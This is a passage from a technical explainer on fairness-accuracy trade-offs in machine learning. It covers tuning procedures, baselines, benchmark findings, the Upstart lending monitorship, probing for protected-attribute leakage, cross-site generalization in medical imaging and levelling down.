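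The assumption that label errors are random is also hard to check, and it may often be false. The assessors in the table misjudged group 2's weaker qualified candidates. This seems at least as plausible as random error, since borderline cases leave the most room for judgement. A model that copies their records already has a measured true positive rate gap of zero, so an equal opportunity constraint changes nothing, and 100 qualified people are still rejected. Sharma and Deshpande acknowledge that simple models like theirs can't represent how historical and social biases arise.

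*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) explains the trade-off in terms of cause and effect, and proposes transforming the data before training to approximate a fairer world. This approach avoids assuming that errors are random, but someone still has to decide what the fairer world looks like.

The most convincing way to check whether fairer models are really less accurate is to test them against a second, more trustworthy set of labels. *ABCFair* (2024) compares fairness methods on a school performance dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels. Fairer models were less accurate on the biased labels but more accurate on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so choosing a method by its results on biased labels, as is usual, would have led to a poor choice. This is only one dataset, but its biased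 labels did not come from a simulation that assumed this result.

A company could do something similar on a small scale by having new assessors judge a random sample of past applications, including rejected ones, without seeing the original decisions. The sample could be small because comparing two models takes much less data than training one. In the example, a model that copies the records misjudges 10% of applicants, while one that accepts the best half of each group misjudges none. A few hundred reassessed applications would be enough to show this difference, provided the new assessors don't share the old double standard.

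## Setting the strength and measuring the loss in practice

Base rates set a minimum for the total error once the parity gap closes. The accuracy a particular model loses depends on the data, the method and the strength λ, so engineers have to measure it.

### A procedure for choosing λ

Before training anything, the engineer splits the data into training, validation and test sets, decides how to measure utility and bias, and writes down a rule for choosing among the results. One possible rule is to take the smallest gap among the settings that lose no more than 2 points of accuracy. Another is to take the most accurate setting with a gap below 5 points. The remaining steps are:

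1. Train the model at λ = 0 and at several larger values, each about three times the last, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. Repeat each setting with at least five random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's initial values and the order of the examples.
2. Measure every run on the validation data and plot utility against bias. The averages for each λ form the trade-off curve, and the scatter around them shows how much depends on luck.
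3. Add simple baselines to the same plot.
4. Apply the rule to the averages.
5. Measure the chosen setting once on the test data, and report the average and the spread over its seeds. An engineer who dislikes the result and goes back for another λ has turned the test set into a second validation set.

The length of training also needs a fixed rule. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, the Fair Fairness Benchmark, found that bias measures usually varied much more than accuracy during training. Stopping when the gap is small is therefore also choosing by luck. They got stable results by stopping every run when the step size, which shrank on a fixed schedule, fell below 0.00001.

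### Cheap baselines

The unmitigated model marks one end of the plot. At the other end is a constant prediction, which gives everyone the most common label and has a parity gap of zero. Anyone can reach the points between them by overwriting a random share m of the model's predictions with that label:

accuracy = (1 − m)·a + m·c

gap = (1 − m)·g

Here a and g are the unmitigated model's accuracy and gap, and c is the accuracy of the constant prediction. On Adult, a is about 85%, c about 75% and g about 17 points. Overwriting a random half of the predictions with the constant one gives an accuracy of 80% and a gap of 8.5 points. A fairness method that reaches the same gap with lower accuracy is worse than this random overwriting.

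Hort and co-authors built this comparison into a tool called Fairea in 2021. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, found that the comparison doesn't work for the accuracy gap, which a constant prediction does not remove when base rates differ.

When people's groups are known, a stronger baseline is to use the model without bias mitigation and set a separate cutoff for each group, which takes minutes and requires no retraining.

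### How one lucky run can mislead

Suppose an unmitigated model has an accuracy of 85% and a parity gap of 16 points, and always making the same prediction would be right 75% of the time. The table compares two methods, with each figure averaged over five seeds. All the numbers are invented.

| λ | Method A, accuracy | Method A, gap | Method B, accuracy | Method B, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 10 | 84.5% | 13 |
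| 3 | 79% | 8 | 83.5% | 8 |
| 10 | 77% | 6 | 82% | 4 |

The same λ can have very different effects in two methods, because one penalty may be numerically much larger than the other. At λ = 1, method A removes 6 points of the gap and method B removes only 3. But method B at λ = 3 has a smaller gap and higher accuracy than method A at λ = 1. Method A at λ = 3 is worse than random overwriting, which would give 80% accuracy at the same gap.

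Suppose that method A's five runs at λ = 3 had gaps of 2, 7, 9, 10 and 12 points, and that the run with the 2-point gap had an accuracy of 80%. A paper that reported only this run would show a smaller gap than any average in the table. Method A would also seem to beat random overwriting easily, since random overwriting gives only about 76% accuracy at the same gap.

The two rules suggested earlier lead to different models here. Allowing a loss of 2 points of accuracy leads to method B at λ = 3, while requiring a gap below 5 points leads to method B at λ = 10. An engineer who sees the plot before choosing the rule can justify either model.

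The size of the test set also affects how precisely the parity gap can be measured. With 500 people in each group and an acceptance rate of about 40%, the gap's standard error is √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 500), or about 3 points, so a measured gap of 4 points could easily be due to chance. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) recommends replacing fixed thresholds with statistical tests suited to the size of the group. Fixed thresholds often raise false alarms about small groups, such as older women of one ethnicity, and miss real differences between large ones.

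### What the large comparisons found

Chen and colleagues ran 17 mitigation methods on eight tasks from five datasets, including Adult, with seven kinds of model and 50 repetitions each. Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of the combinations of method, task and model. Bias fell significantly in only 46% of cases, averaged over four measures. Of these measures, the demographic parity gap fell most often (59%) and the accuracy gap least often (24%). In a quarter of the runs they compared with Fairea's baseline, both bias and performance got worse.

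The prototype method of Zemel and colleagues reduced bias most often, in 71% of cases, but it also lowered performance the most. Reweighting the training examples lowered performance the least, and in 77% of runs it either improved both bias and performance or beat random overwriting. No method had the best trade-off in every case, and the one that had it most often did so in only 30%.

These percentages measure how often performance fell, not how far. Chen and colleagues called an effect large if it was at least 0.8 times the spread between runs. For an ordinary model on Adult, Han and colleagues measured a spread in accuracy of about 0.3 points, so a drop of 0.3 points could count as large even though many employers would accept it.

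The results also depended on the choice of bias measure. Chen and colleagues tested a method that changes uncertain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group. A version tuned to reduce the parity gap worsened both that gap and accuracy in 1.3% of runs. The same version worsened both accuracy and the average of the true positive and false positive rate gaps in 22.6% of runs.

Han and colleagues varied the strength, λ, which gives a better picture of the whole curve. They ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets. For most methods, a larger λ reliably reduced the gap, but adversarial training on a model's output showed no clear pattern. An HSIC penalty had the best overall trade-off between bias and performance, although it did less well on images.

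They also found that some popular datasets are poorly suited to testing a method. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, the parity gap between women and men was 7.4 points before any mitigation, with a spread of 4.4 points between runs. On a US employment dataset, the gap was only 0.6 points, which leaves almost nothing to reduce.

More recent methods are modestly better. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proposed Correlation Tuning, which changes the recorded group of some people in the training data until group and label are uncorrelated. Among the 1,000 job applicants in the earlier example, it would record 83 of the 250 qualified people in group 1 as members of group 2, giving both groups a base rate of 40%. A second version searches for the share of people to move that gives the best total score for performance and bias.

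Xiao and colleagues tested both versions against five other methods on ten tasks, with six kinds of model and 20 runs each. For logistic regression on Adult, the second version reduced the true positive rate gap between women and men from 27 to 2 points, while accuracy fell from 82% to 81%. The second version beat Fairea's baseline in 79.9% of cases, compared with 76.7% for the best rival. In the earlier study, simple reweighting beat the baseline in 77% of cases. The two studies used partly different tasks and models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest a large improvement.

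Two of the rival methods, which add synthetic people to the training data, roughly doubled the parity gap for one protected attribute, such as race, when they targeted the other, such as gender. The validation plot should therefore cover every protected attribute, including those the method doesn't target.

### Language models on the same tasks

In April 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared eight classical methods with eight that use a large language model to make the prediction. The language model receives a person's record as a sentence, along with 16 labelled examples. Its mitigation methods differ mainly in how they choose the examples, for instance by taking them all from the disadvantaged group. These are the results on Adult for women and men, with gaps in percentage points:

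| Approach | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical models, no mitigation | 84.9% | 18.1 | 9.6 |
| Classical models, average of eight methods | 83.4% | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples, average of eight methods | 78.5% | 15.4 | 10.3 |
| Four newer language models, same eight methods | 76.6% | 21.0 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini trained on the full data, no mitigation | 87.1% | 16.8 | 5.5 |

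Across all six tasks, the classical methods were 11% more accurate than GPT-4o-mini with examples, and their parity gaps were 48% smaller. The newer language models were GPT-5 and three competitors from about the same time, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Earlier studies had reported much better results for language models. Li and colleagues traced part of the difference to those studies' test sets, which had equal numbers of each combination of group and label. Using the natural proportions of the Adult dataset instead raised the language models' parity gap by 138% on average. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because the base rates for women and men differ by about 20 points in the natural data and balancing the test set removes that difference.

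Training GPT-4o-mini on all the data, instead of showing it 16 examples, removed most of its disadvantage. Adding one classical method lowered the parity gap to 13.3 points and the true positive rate gap to 1.6, with an accuracy of 86.7%. Adding another reduced the parity gap to 1.7 points, but accuracy fell to 78.7%, not far above that of a constant prediction. Li and colleagues found no significant advantage in fairness over classical methods on any task. This is only weak evidence that the methods are equally fair, because they repeated the test just three times on one split of the data.

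### When the loss was negligible

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, reported almost no loss of accuracy. They studied four programmes that had too few resources to help everyone. A Kansas county could offer mental health outreach to only 500 people at risk of returning to jail, San Jose could inspect only some of its apartment buildings, and El Salvador could support only some of the students likely to drop out. The fourth programme was hypothetical and would help 1,000 school projects on a crowdfunding site.

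They measured performance by precision among the people or projects selected, and fairness by comparing true positive rates between groups. They ranked people by score within each group, then used past data to work out how many to take from the top of each list so that the true positive rates matched and the total stayed the same. They applied those numbers to the next period.

Before the adjustment, the Kansas model's true positive rate was about 50% higher for White people than for others, and the disparity in El Salvador was larger. The adjustment greatly reduced the disparities, and precision changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any of the four cases. In Kansas, one point would equal five people out of 500.

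The choice of fairness measure matters more to the small loss than the use of precision does. A model can have equal true positive rates across groups without making errors, even when base rates differ, but demographic parity would then require some errors. Measuring the loss in precision doesn't explain why it is small. When the number of people selected is fixed, precision determines accuracy, and a few wrong selections change precision more than accuracy because precision covers only the people selected.

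Limited resources probably helped too. The programmes selected only people with high scores, and Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that true positives are common on both sides of such a cutoff. Suppose 40 people just above the cutoff lose their places to 40 people just below it in another group. If 50% of the first 40 and 45% of the second 40 need help, the programme reaches two fewer people in need. With 500 places, its precision falls by 0.4 percentage points.

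The method also changed less than many of those in the large comparisons did. Separate cutoffs leave the model and the ranking within each group unchanged, whereas a penalty or an adversary changes how the model scores everyone.

Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses when a programme can help more people, or when the data predict outcomes much less well for one group. They found no statistically significant difference in precision, but some of their comparisons covered only a few periods and could have missed a small difference. Still, they mostly studied real programmes and tested on later data, so their results are better evidence about this kind of decision than another result on the Adult dataset would be.

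### The dispute over Upstart's lending model

Upstart, an American lending platform, uses machine learning and data such as borrowers' education to approve and price loans. After critics raised concerns about discrimination, it agreed with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center in December 2020 to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor's last public account, explains that US law, with few exceptions, prohibits using a protected attribute as a variable in a credit model. Separate cutoffs for each group would therefore have been legally risky. Correlation Tuning would have been risky too, because it can affect an ordinary classifier only if the protected attribute is one of its inputs.

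The law, as the monitor described it, also covered disparate impact, meaning harm to a protected group without intent to discriminate. A lender whose model had such an impact needed a legitimate business reason to use it. Even then, the lender had to adopt a less discriminatory alternative if one served the same purpose.

The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a proxy for race, but it found that Black applicants were less likely to be approved. In 2022 it identified an alternative model that had a smaller disparity and would probably have been viable. Relman Colfax explains that the monitor recommended a method for finding alternatives, rather than that particular model, because Upstart had already updated its own model by then.

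Upstart accepted nearly all the recommendations but not the test for whether an alternative is accurate enough. Any measurement of accuracy is uncertain, and the monitor wanted to accept an alternative that was likely to perform within the existing model's range of uncertainty. Upstart argued that this would make its models unacceptably inaccurate. The monitor was unconvinced, but conceded that a court might require the alternative's measured performance to equal the existing model's. According to a joint statement published by Upstart, the company offered its own alternative, but the monitor did not validate the improvements Upstart claimed. The monitorship ended without agreement.

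Requiring equal measured performance seems too strict. If Upstart retrained its existing model with a different seed, the new version would score slightly lower about half the time and fail this requirement. But under the monitor's test, a smaller test set gives a wider range and so permits a larger loss. Comparing both models on the same applicants or setting the largest acceptable loss in advance would reduce this problem.

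The choice of baseline also affects how fair a model looks. Upstart's Nathaniel Hoopes wrote to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, that the company's model approved 116% more Black applicants than a traditional credit model would. That can be true even if Upstart's model still approves Black applicants less often than White applicants.

### US lending rules since 2024

In January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) was still pressing lenders to search for less discriminatory models. Its examiners had linked some institutions' credit card scoring models to disparities, particularly for Black applicants, and told those institutions to look for alternatives, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025).

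Federal policy then changed. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies, by executive order, to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed amending Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to say that the Act does not cover disparate impact. A lender choosing a model needs to check the current regulation before relying on the monitor's account of the law.

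States can also enforce their own rules. National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations* describes a settlement with a student lender that allegedly failed to test its models for disparate impact. The state also objected to the lender's use of default rates at applicants' colleges, which it said led to worse outcomes for some racial groups.

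## Testing whether the attribute and the bias are gone

After mitigation, an auditor needs to test separately whether the protected attribute can still be predicted from the representation and whether the model's decisions still differ between groups. The adversary from training is not a reliable test for the attribute, so the auditor trains new probes on the finished model.

### The probing procedure

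1. Freeze the model, so that nothing in it changes during the test.
2. Find people whose data played no part in training the model or fitting the edit. Divide them into training, validation and test sets for the probes, with all of one person's records in the same set.
3. Compute their representations and train several kinds of probe to predict the attribute. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, used logistic regression, boosted decision trees and three neural networks, and reported the highest score.
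4. Compare the best probe with guessing.
5. Repeat the test among people who have the same true label.
6. Measure the outcome gaps in the model's decisions.

Step 4 matters because groups are rarely the same size, and a probe can be right most of the time by always predicting the larger one. One solution is to report the AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other. Whatever the group sizes, an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The size of the test set matters too. With 1,000 people split equally between two groups, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 52% could easily be luck but 56% probably isn't.

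Step 5 separates information about the group from information about the task. In the example of the 1,000 applicants, the perfect predictor's output helps predict an applicant's group across all applicants, but not among applicants with the same label.

A successful probe shows that the attribute is recoverable, but if every probe fails, the attribute may still be present in a form that those probes couldn't detect with the available data.

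### Removals that didn't work

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a neural network to classify tweets as positive or negative while training an adversary to predict the writer's race. The race labels came from earlier research that inferred race from location and wording. The data had equal numbers of each combination of race and sentiment, so random guessing would be right half the time.

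After 50 passes through the training data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, no better than guessing. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network of the same design on its representations. The new network was right 56.0% of the time on the same tweets, and 59.7% of the time in a further test with 166,000 tweets the encoder had never processed. Without adversarial training, a new network had reached 64.5%, so adversarial training had removed some of the information, but far from all of it. For the other combinations of task and attribute, which included gender and age, new networks were right 57.3% to 63.1% of the time after adversarial training.

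One likely reason is that the adversary has to learn from representations that keep changing, while a new probe can train on a fixed set for as long as it needs. Elazar and Goldberg found that new networks could recover race even from the encoder's training tweets, which rules out the explanation that the encoder had hidden race only in those tweets. They also found that the tweets whose authors' race was easiest to identify contained rarer words, whose representations the encoder had fewer chances to adjust.

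Larger adversaries, a higher λ and several adversaries at once each helped in some cases, but no setting was best everywhere. Using five adversaries lowered the new network's accuracy at predicting race to 54.8%. With ten, the model could no longer learn to classify sentiment.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found a similar problem in word embeddings. They examined two methods that had greatly reduced bias as measured along the direction from "she" to "he". The first was the 2016 projection by Bolukbasi and co-authors, and the second trained new embeddings with most of the gender information in the last position, which users could then drop.

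Gonen and Goldberg left out words that refer to gender by definition, such as "mother". They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" before debiasing and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", then used a standard algorithm to sort the debiased embeddings into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words after projection and 85.6% after the other method. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy after projection and 96.5% after the other method.

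These were the most strongly gendered words, so the figures would probably be lower for the whole vocabulary. But the reason the methods failed applies to other words too. Both methods changed how close "nurse" was to words like "she", but left it close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A hiring model could still learn to treat such words alike.

Later methods such as INLP and LEACE hid attributes from linear classifiers. Other researchers used kernels to expand each representation into a richer set of features, then erased the attribute linearly from those features. Akbari and colleagues point out that a probe that combines the new features nonlinearly can still recover the attribute, as a nonlinear probe could in the four-person example. Papers on nonlinear erasure now commonly test against nonlinear probes.

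The two kinds of probe can give very different results. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used LEACE to erase age, race and sex from the representations of RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray model. The table gives the probes' AUROC before and after erasure.

| Attribute | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.872 → 0.511 | 0.853 → 0.692 |
| Race | 0.802 → 0.541 | 0.804 → 0.666 |
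| Sex | 0.998 → 0.683 | 0.998 → 0.994 |

An auditor who used only linear probes would conclude that most of the information about sex had gone, even though a small neural network could still recover it almost perfectly. Even the linear probe did better than LEACE's guarantee suggests. Askari and Golnari think this may be because they fitted LEACE to individual images but gave the probes each patient's average over several images. The guarantee covers only the data used for fitting, so the test should use representations in the form the final system will receive.

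### When the probe itself misleads

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that probes are unreliable for both detecting and removing an attribute. A probe learns to use any information that helps predict the attribute. If most of the surgeons in the data are men, a gender probe will also use evidence about surgery. Kumar and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the gender evidence alone would give perfect accuracy, because a linear classifier trained to separate the groups by the widest possible margin can widen it by using both kinds of evidence.

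This matters for methods such as INLP, which delete the direction a probe finds. Suppose a representation has two numbers, the first for occupation and the second for gender, and a fair classifier accepts anyone whose first number is above zero. It accepts people at both (1, 2) and (1, −2). A probe for gender should use only the second number, but because gender and occupation are correlated, it uses both and finds the direction (0.6, 0.8). Deleting that direction moves the first person to (−0.32, 0.24) and the second to (1.6, −1.2). The classifier now rejects the first person and accepts the second, although they differed only in gender.

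Kumar and colleagues tested this on three text datasets and one artificial one. They first trained "clean" classifiers only on examples where the unwanted attribute had a single value, so the classifiers didn't use it. Removing the attribute should then not have affected them. But whenever the attribute and label were correlated, INLP eventually reduced the classifiers to random guessing on one text dataset and to below 60% accuracy on the other two, where guessing gives 50%.

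Stopping early did not solve the problem. In the artificial data, the task was to detect number words, and the unwanted attribute was sentence length. When length and label agreed in 80% of examples, the clean classifier had become sensitive to length by the time its accuracy began to fall, and changing the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. Adversarial training could also make a clean classifier start using the unwanted attribute.

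For detection, the lesson is that a probe above chance may be reading only legitimate evidence about the task. The attribute can also be present without the classifier using it. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose a test of the classifier's behaviour, the spuriousness score:

score = |1 − accuracy on exceptions / clean classifier's accuracy on exceptions|

The exceptions are people who don't fit the usual association, such as female surgeons and male nurses. If a classifier labels 60% of them correctly and a clean classifier labels 80% correctly, the score is 0.25. Computing the score requires examples labelled for both the task and the attribute, and a clean classifier for comparison, which is hard to train with few examples.

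These objections are strongest against methods that use a probe to decide what to delete. LEACE uses the groups' averages instead, but it can also remove evidence about the task when the groups' base rates differ. A probe is still useful as a test if the auditor compares people with the same label or balances the data, as Elazar and Goldberg did.

### Leakage without unfair outcomes, and the reverse

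A model's output can have no leakage and still violate equalized odds. Suppose half of each group is qualified, and a model accepts all the qualified people in group 1 and all the unqualified people in group 2. It accepts half of each group, so knowing its answer doesn't help anyone guess a person's group, yet the true positive rate is 100% in group 1 and zero in group 2. This example contradicts Elazar and Goldberg's claim, made in an appendix, that a representation without leakage guarantees equalized odds in data as balanced as theirs.

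Parikh and colleagues got a less extreme result when they removed a protected attribute from Dutch census data. They had first widened the difference in base rates by dropping half the positive examples from the group that had fewer. One version of their method made the representations of the two groups match overall, and the other made them match among people with the same label. The task and probe columns in the table give AUROC.

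| Method | Task | Probe, everyone | Probe, same label | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Match overall | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Match within each label | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Matching the groups overall brought the ordinary probe's score close to chance and nearly closed the parity gap, but the equalized odds gap grew to six times its original size. This problem was visible in the score of the probe for people with the same label, which didn't fall at all. Matching within each label left almost no equalized odds gap but plenty of leakage overall. An auditor should therefore use the ordinary probe if the aim is demographic parity and the same-label probe if the aim is equalized odds.

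Removal sometimes narrows the equalized odds gap instead of widening it. When Parikh and colleagues trained models to detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, matching overall reduced the gap between women and men from 0.10 to 0.05, and matching within each label reduced it to 0.02. Removal was less complete there, with a probe AUROC of about 0.6. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits partly because their methods also removed only some of the information.

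Incomplete erasure also helped in the experiment by Askari and Golnari. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom the model classifies as healthy. Patients under 40 were underdiagnosed more often than the largest age group. LEACE reduced this gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with one encoder, but only from 13.6 to 10.1 points with RAD-DINO, where a nonlinear probe could still partly recover age. For patients over 80, the first encoder's gap went from 2.7 points in their favour to 3.5 points against them. Each encoder was run three times, so the smaller changes are uncertain.

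Leakage matters most when other people will train new classifiers on the representation. The outcome gap matters more for a single classifier used inside one company.

### Differences that the outputs don't show

An attribute can influence a language model's internal value without visibly changing its answers. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for this in two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3 8B. They found a direction for expertise by comparing each model's average activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those for sentences from beginners. A new activation's position along this direction is its expertise score.

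They then asked 100 questions about each of 20 occupations and added a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman". The expertise score changed with the user's stated race, gender or income. The reading level of the answers, which they calculated from sentence length and vocabulary, changed with income but hardly changed with race or gender. The score was higher for people who said they worked in the relevant occupation, and pushing activations along the direction raised the reading level, so the score wasn't just noise.

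The differences didn't follow one stereotype. The smaller Gemma model had higher scores for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users, while the larger one had high scores for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Stating the user's occupation generally narrowed the differences in two of the models but often widened them in the larger Gemma model. Reading level is a crude measure of an answer, so the test could have missed differences in correctness or tone.

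To test whether the direction could affect a decision, Fuentes and Mueller adapted the hiring task of Karvonen and Marks. Steering towards expertise raised the smaller Gemma model's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering away from it lowered the rate to 24.8%. In the larger Gemma model, steering towards expertise had no effect, but steering away lowered the rate from 78.4% to 52.7%. Steering Llama raised its rate from 95.3% to 98.9% in one direction and lowered it to 41.2% in the other.

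Without steering, hiring rates didn't differ significantly by race or gender. The paper's main text suggests that the internal scores did, but its appendix reports no significant differences in those either. So the hiring experiment shows that shifting an internal score can change decisions, but not whether a candidate's race or gender ever shifts it enough to do so. Steering towards collaboration or adaptability also raised Llama's hiring rate to 100%, so the effect isn't specific to expertise. An auditor who finds an internal difference like this has good reason to test more prompts and more kinds of output, but the difference isn't evidence of discrimination by itself.

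### When the model moves to another hospital

A model that passes these tests on one population may fail them on another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four protected attributes and six training methods, including ordinary training, reweighting and adversaries. They measured the gap between groups in the error most likely to delay treatment, such as missing a disease, and then tested the same models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

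In Boston, ordinary models missed an enlarged heart about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in another. The best mitigated models closed this gap with similar overall performance. Models from which a probe could recover more demographic information also tended to have larger gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise a healthy X-ray, and 0.59 for sex when it was to detect a collapsed lung.

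Models that performed well in Boston generally performed well elsewhere, but fairness often didn't carry over. For five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps at the new sites, and for another three the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation between the gaps in Boston and those at the new sites ranged from 0.98, for age and fluid around the lungs, to −0.50, for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race.

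The change in a gap is simple to break down:

new gap = old gap + (change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate)

One model trained on the Californian data was about equally likely to classify ill women and ill men as healthy. On the Boston data, this error became 3.9 points more common for women and 0.8 points more common for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points that no one could have detected from the Californian results.

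Yang and colleagues also compared rules for choosing a model when only the Boston data are available. Across 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute, choosing the model with the least leakage led to smaller outcome gaps on the external data, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. The paper's extremely small p-values seem to come from treating 1,000 resamples of these 42 results as separate observations, so the finding is less certain than such values would normally indicate. The finding is still a reason to measure leakage even when the outcome gap looks acceptable.

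Parikh and colleagues (2026) explain one way fairness can fail to transfer. A group's representations mix those of its positive and negative cases in proportions set by the base rate. If a disease becomes more common in one group, that group's mixture changes, and representations that used to match overall across groups no longer do. In their test, models trained on data with equal base rates had a parity gap of 0.02, which grew to 0.19 when the base rates diverged. Matching representations within each label kept the equalized odds gap at 0.05 or below. This assumes positive and negative cases still look the same as before, which may not be true if a new hospital uses different scanners.

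Askari and Golnari also found a different pattern of gaps on a second X-ray dataset and decided not to combine the results. Accuracy can also fall on outside data. The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that models lost up to 24% in specificity, the share of people without a condition whom the model correctly clears. If such a loss falls mostly on one group, it creates a gap even in a model that had none.

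### When to withhold approval

Some leakage is acceptable if the outcome gaps are small and nobody else will receive the representation. An auditor should withhold approval in any of these cases:

- The only evidence of removal is the training adversary's failure, or the failure of linear probes when recipients could use nonlinear ones.
- The model has to satisfy equalized odds, and a probe can still identify the group well among people with the same label while the outcome gap is untested.
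- Probes fail, but task performance has fallen to that of a constant prediction.
- The removal method makes a clean classifier start using the attribute.
- People in the test set also appear in the training data, or the developers chose λ after seeing the test results.
- The developers measured leakage or benchmark scores but not the decisions or text that the system will produce in use.
- The confidence interval for a group's outcome gap extends beyond the agreed limit. For a small group, this may mean only that the auditor needs more data.
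- The test data come from a different hospital, region or period from the one where the model will run, and nobody has arranged to measure the gaps again there.

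## Which groups gain and which lose

A gap between two groups can narrow because the worse-off group gains, because the better-off group loses, or because both lose and the better-off group loses more. Suppose a model finds 80% of the qualified people in group 1 and 60% in group 2. The table shows three ways to cut this 20-point gap to 4 points. The last column applies the rates to the 1,000 applicants, where group 1 has 250 qualified people and group 2 has 150.

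| What happens | True positive rate, group 1 | True positive rate, group 2 | Qualified people found, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 2 gains | 80% → 80% | 60% → 76% | 290 → 314 |
| Group 1 loses | 80% → 64% | 60% → 60% | 290 → 250 |
| Both lose | 80% → 54% | 60% → 50% | 290 → 210 |

These three models differ in quality, but the gap alone doesn't show it. In the last two rows, the gap closes without helping anyone, which philosophers and lawyers call levelling down. The adversary that Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell trained on the Adult dataset came close to this. It closed the gap in true positive rates, and almost all of the change came from a lower rate for men.

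### Why the better-off group loses

Many methods help one group and hurt the other, giving results such as 72% and 68%. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain that this results from closing a gap while keeping as much accuracy as possible. Accuracy falls least when a method changes the decisions the model is least sure about, and both groups have some of those.

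Suppose the model's probabilities are accurate and it accepts everyone above 0.5. Accepting someone with a probability p below 0.5 adds 1 − 2p expected errors, which is 0.1 at p = 0.45 and 0.3 at p = 0.35. Rejecting someone at 0.55 also adds 0.1. So accepting one person from group 2 at 0.45 and rejecting one from group 1 at 0.55 adds 0.2 expected errors, while accepting two people from group 2, at 0.45 and 0.35, adds 0.4. If the groups are the same size, both options narrow the demographic parity gap equally, so a program that maximises accuracy chooses the first option.

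Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. The gaps between groups narrowed because the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's fell.

### Images and text

In image classification, fairness methods can make performance worse for both groups. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) compared fairness methods with ordinary training on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels such as "eyeglasses". The methods included adversaries, penalties and oversampling, and the protected attribute was gender. Most of them narrowed the gaps between women and men but lowered accuracy for both. All but one also lowered the true positive rate.

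Zietlow and colleagues blame the size of the models. A large neural network can learn its training images almost perfectly, so both groups have a true positive rate near 100% on those images and a penalty has almost no gap to reduce. The gap appears on new images, where the network makes more mistakes for one group. A model that guesses at random has no true positive rate gap, so almost anything that makes a network worse overall can shrink the gap. This explanation doesn't cover demographic parity, which perfect predictions can violate.

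If the problem is poor performance on new images, more varied training data should help. Zietlow and colleagues generated synthetic photographs by blending similar ones with the same label. With 10,000 original training images, the method raised accuracy for the worse-off gender from 85.7% to 85.9% and overall accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. Although both accuracies rose slightly, the true positive rate gap widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so anyone who judged the method by that gap would have rejected it.

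In *Fair Without Leveling Down*, Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) studied groups that combine several attributes. They trained models to recognise smiles in CelebA, with groups defined by sex, youth, attractiveness and pale skin, and to detect anxiety from people's written answers. The table gives the lowest and highest false positive rates among the groups. FairGrad adjusts the groups' weights during training, and Fair MixUp trains on blends of examples from different groups.

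| Method | Smiles, best-off group | Smiles, worst-off group | Anxiety, best-off group | Anxiety, worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
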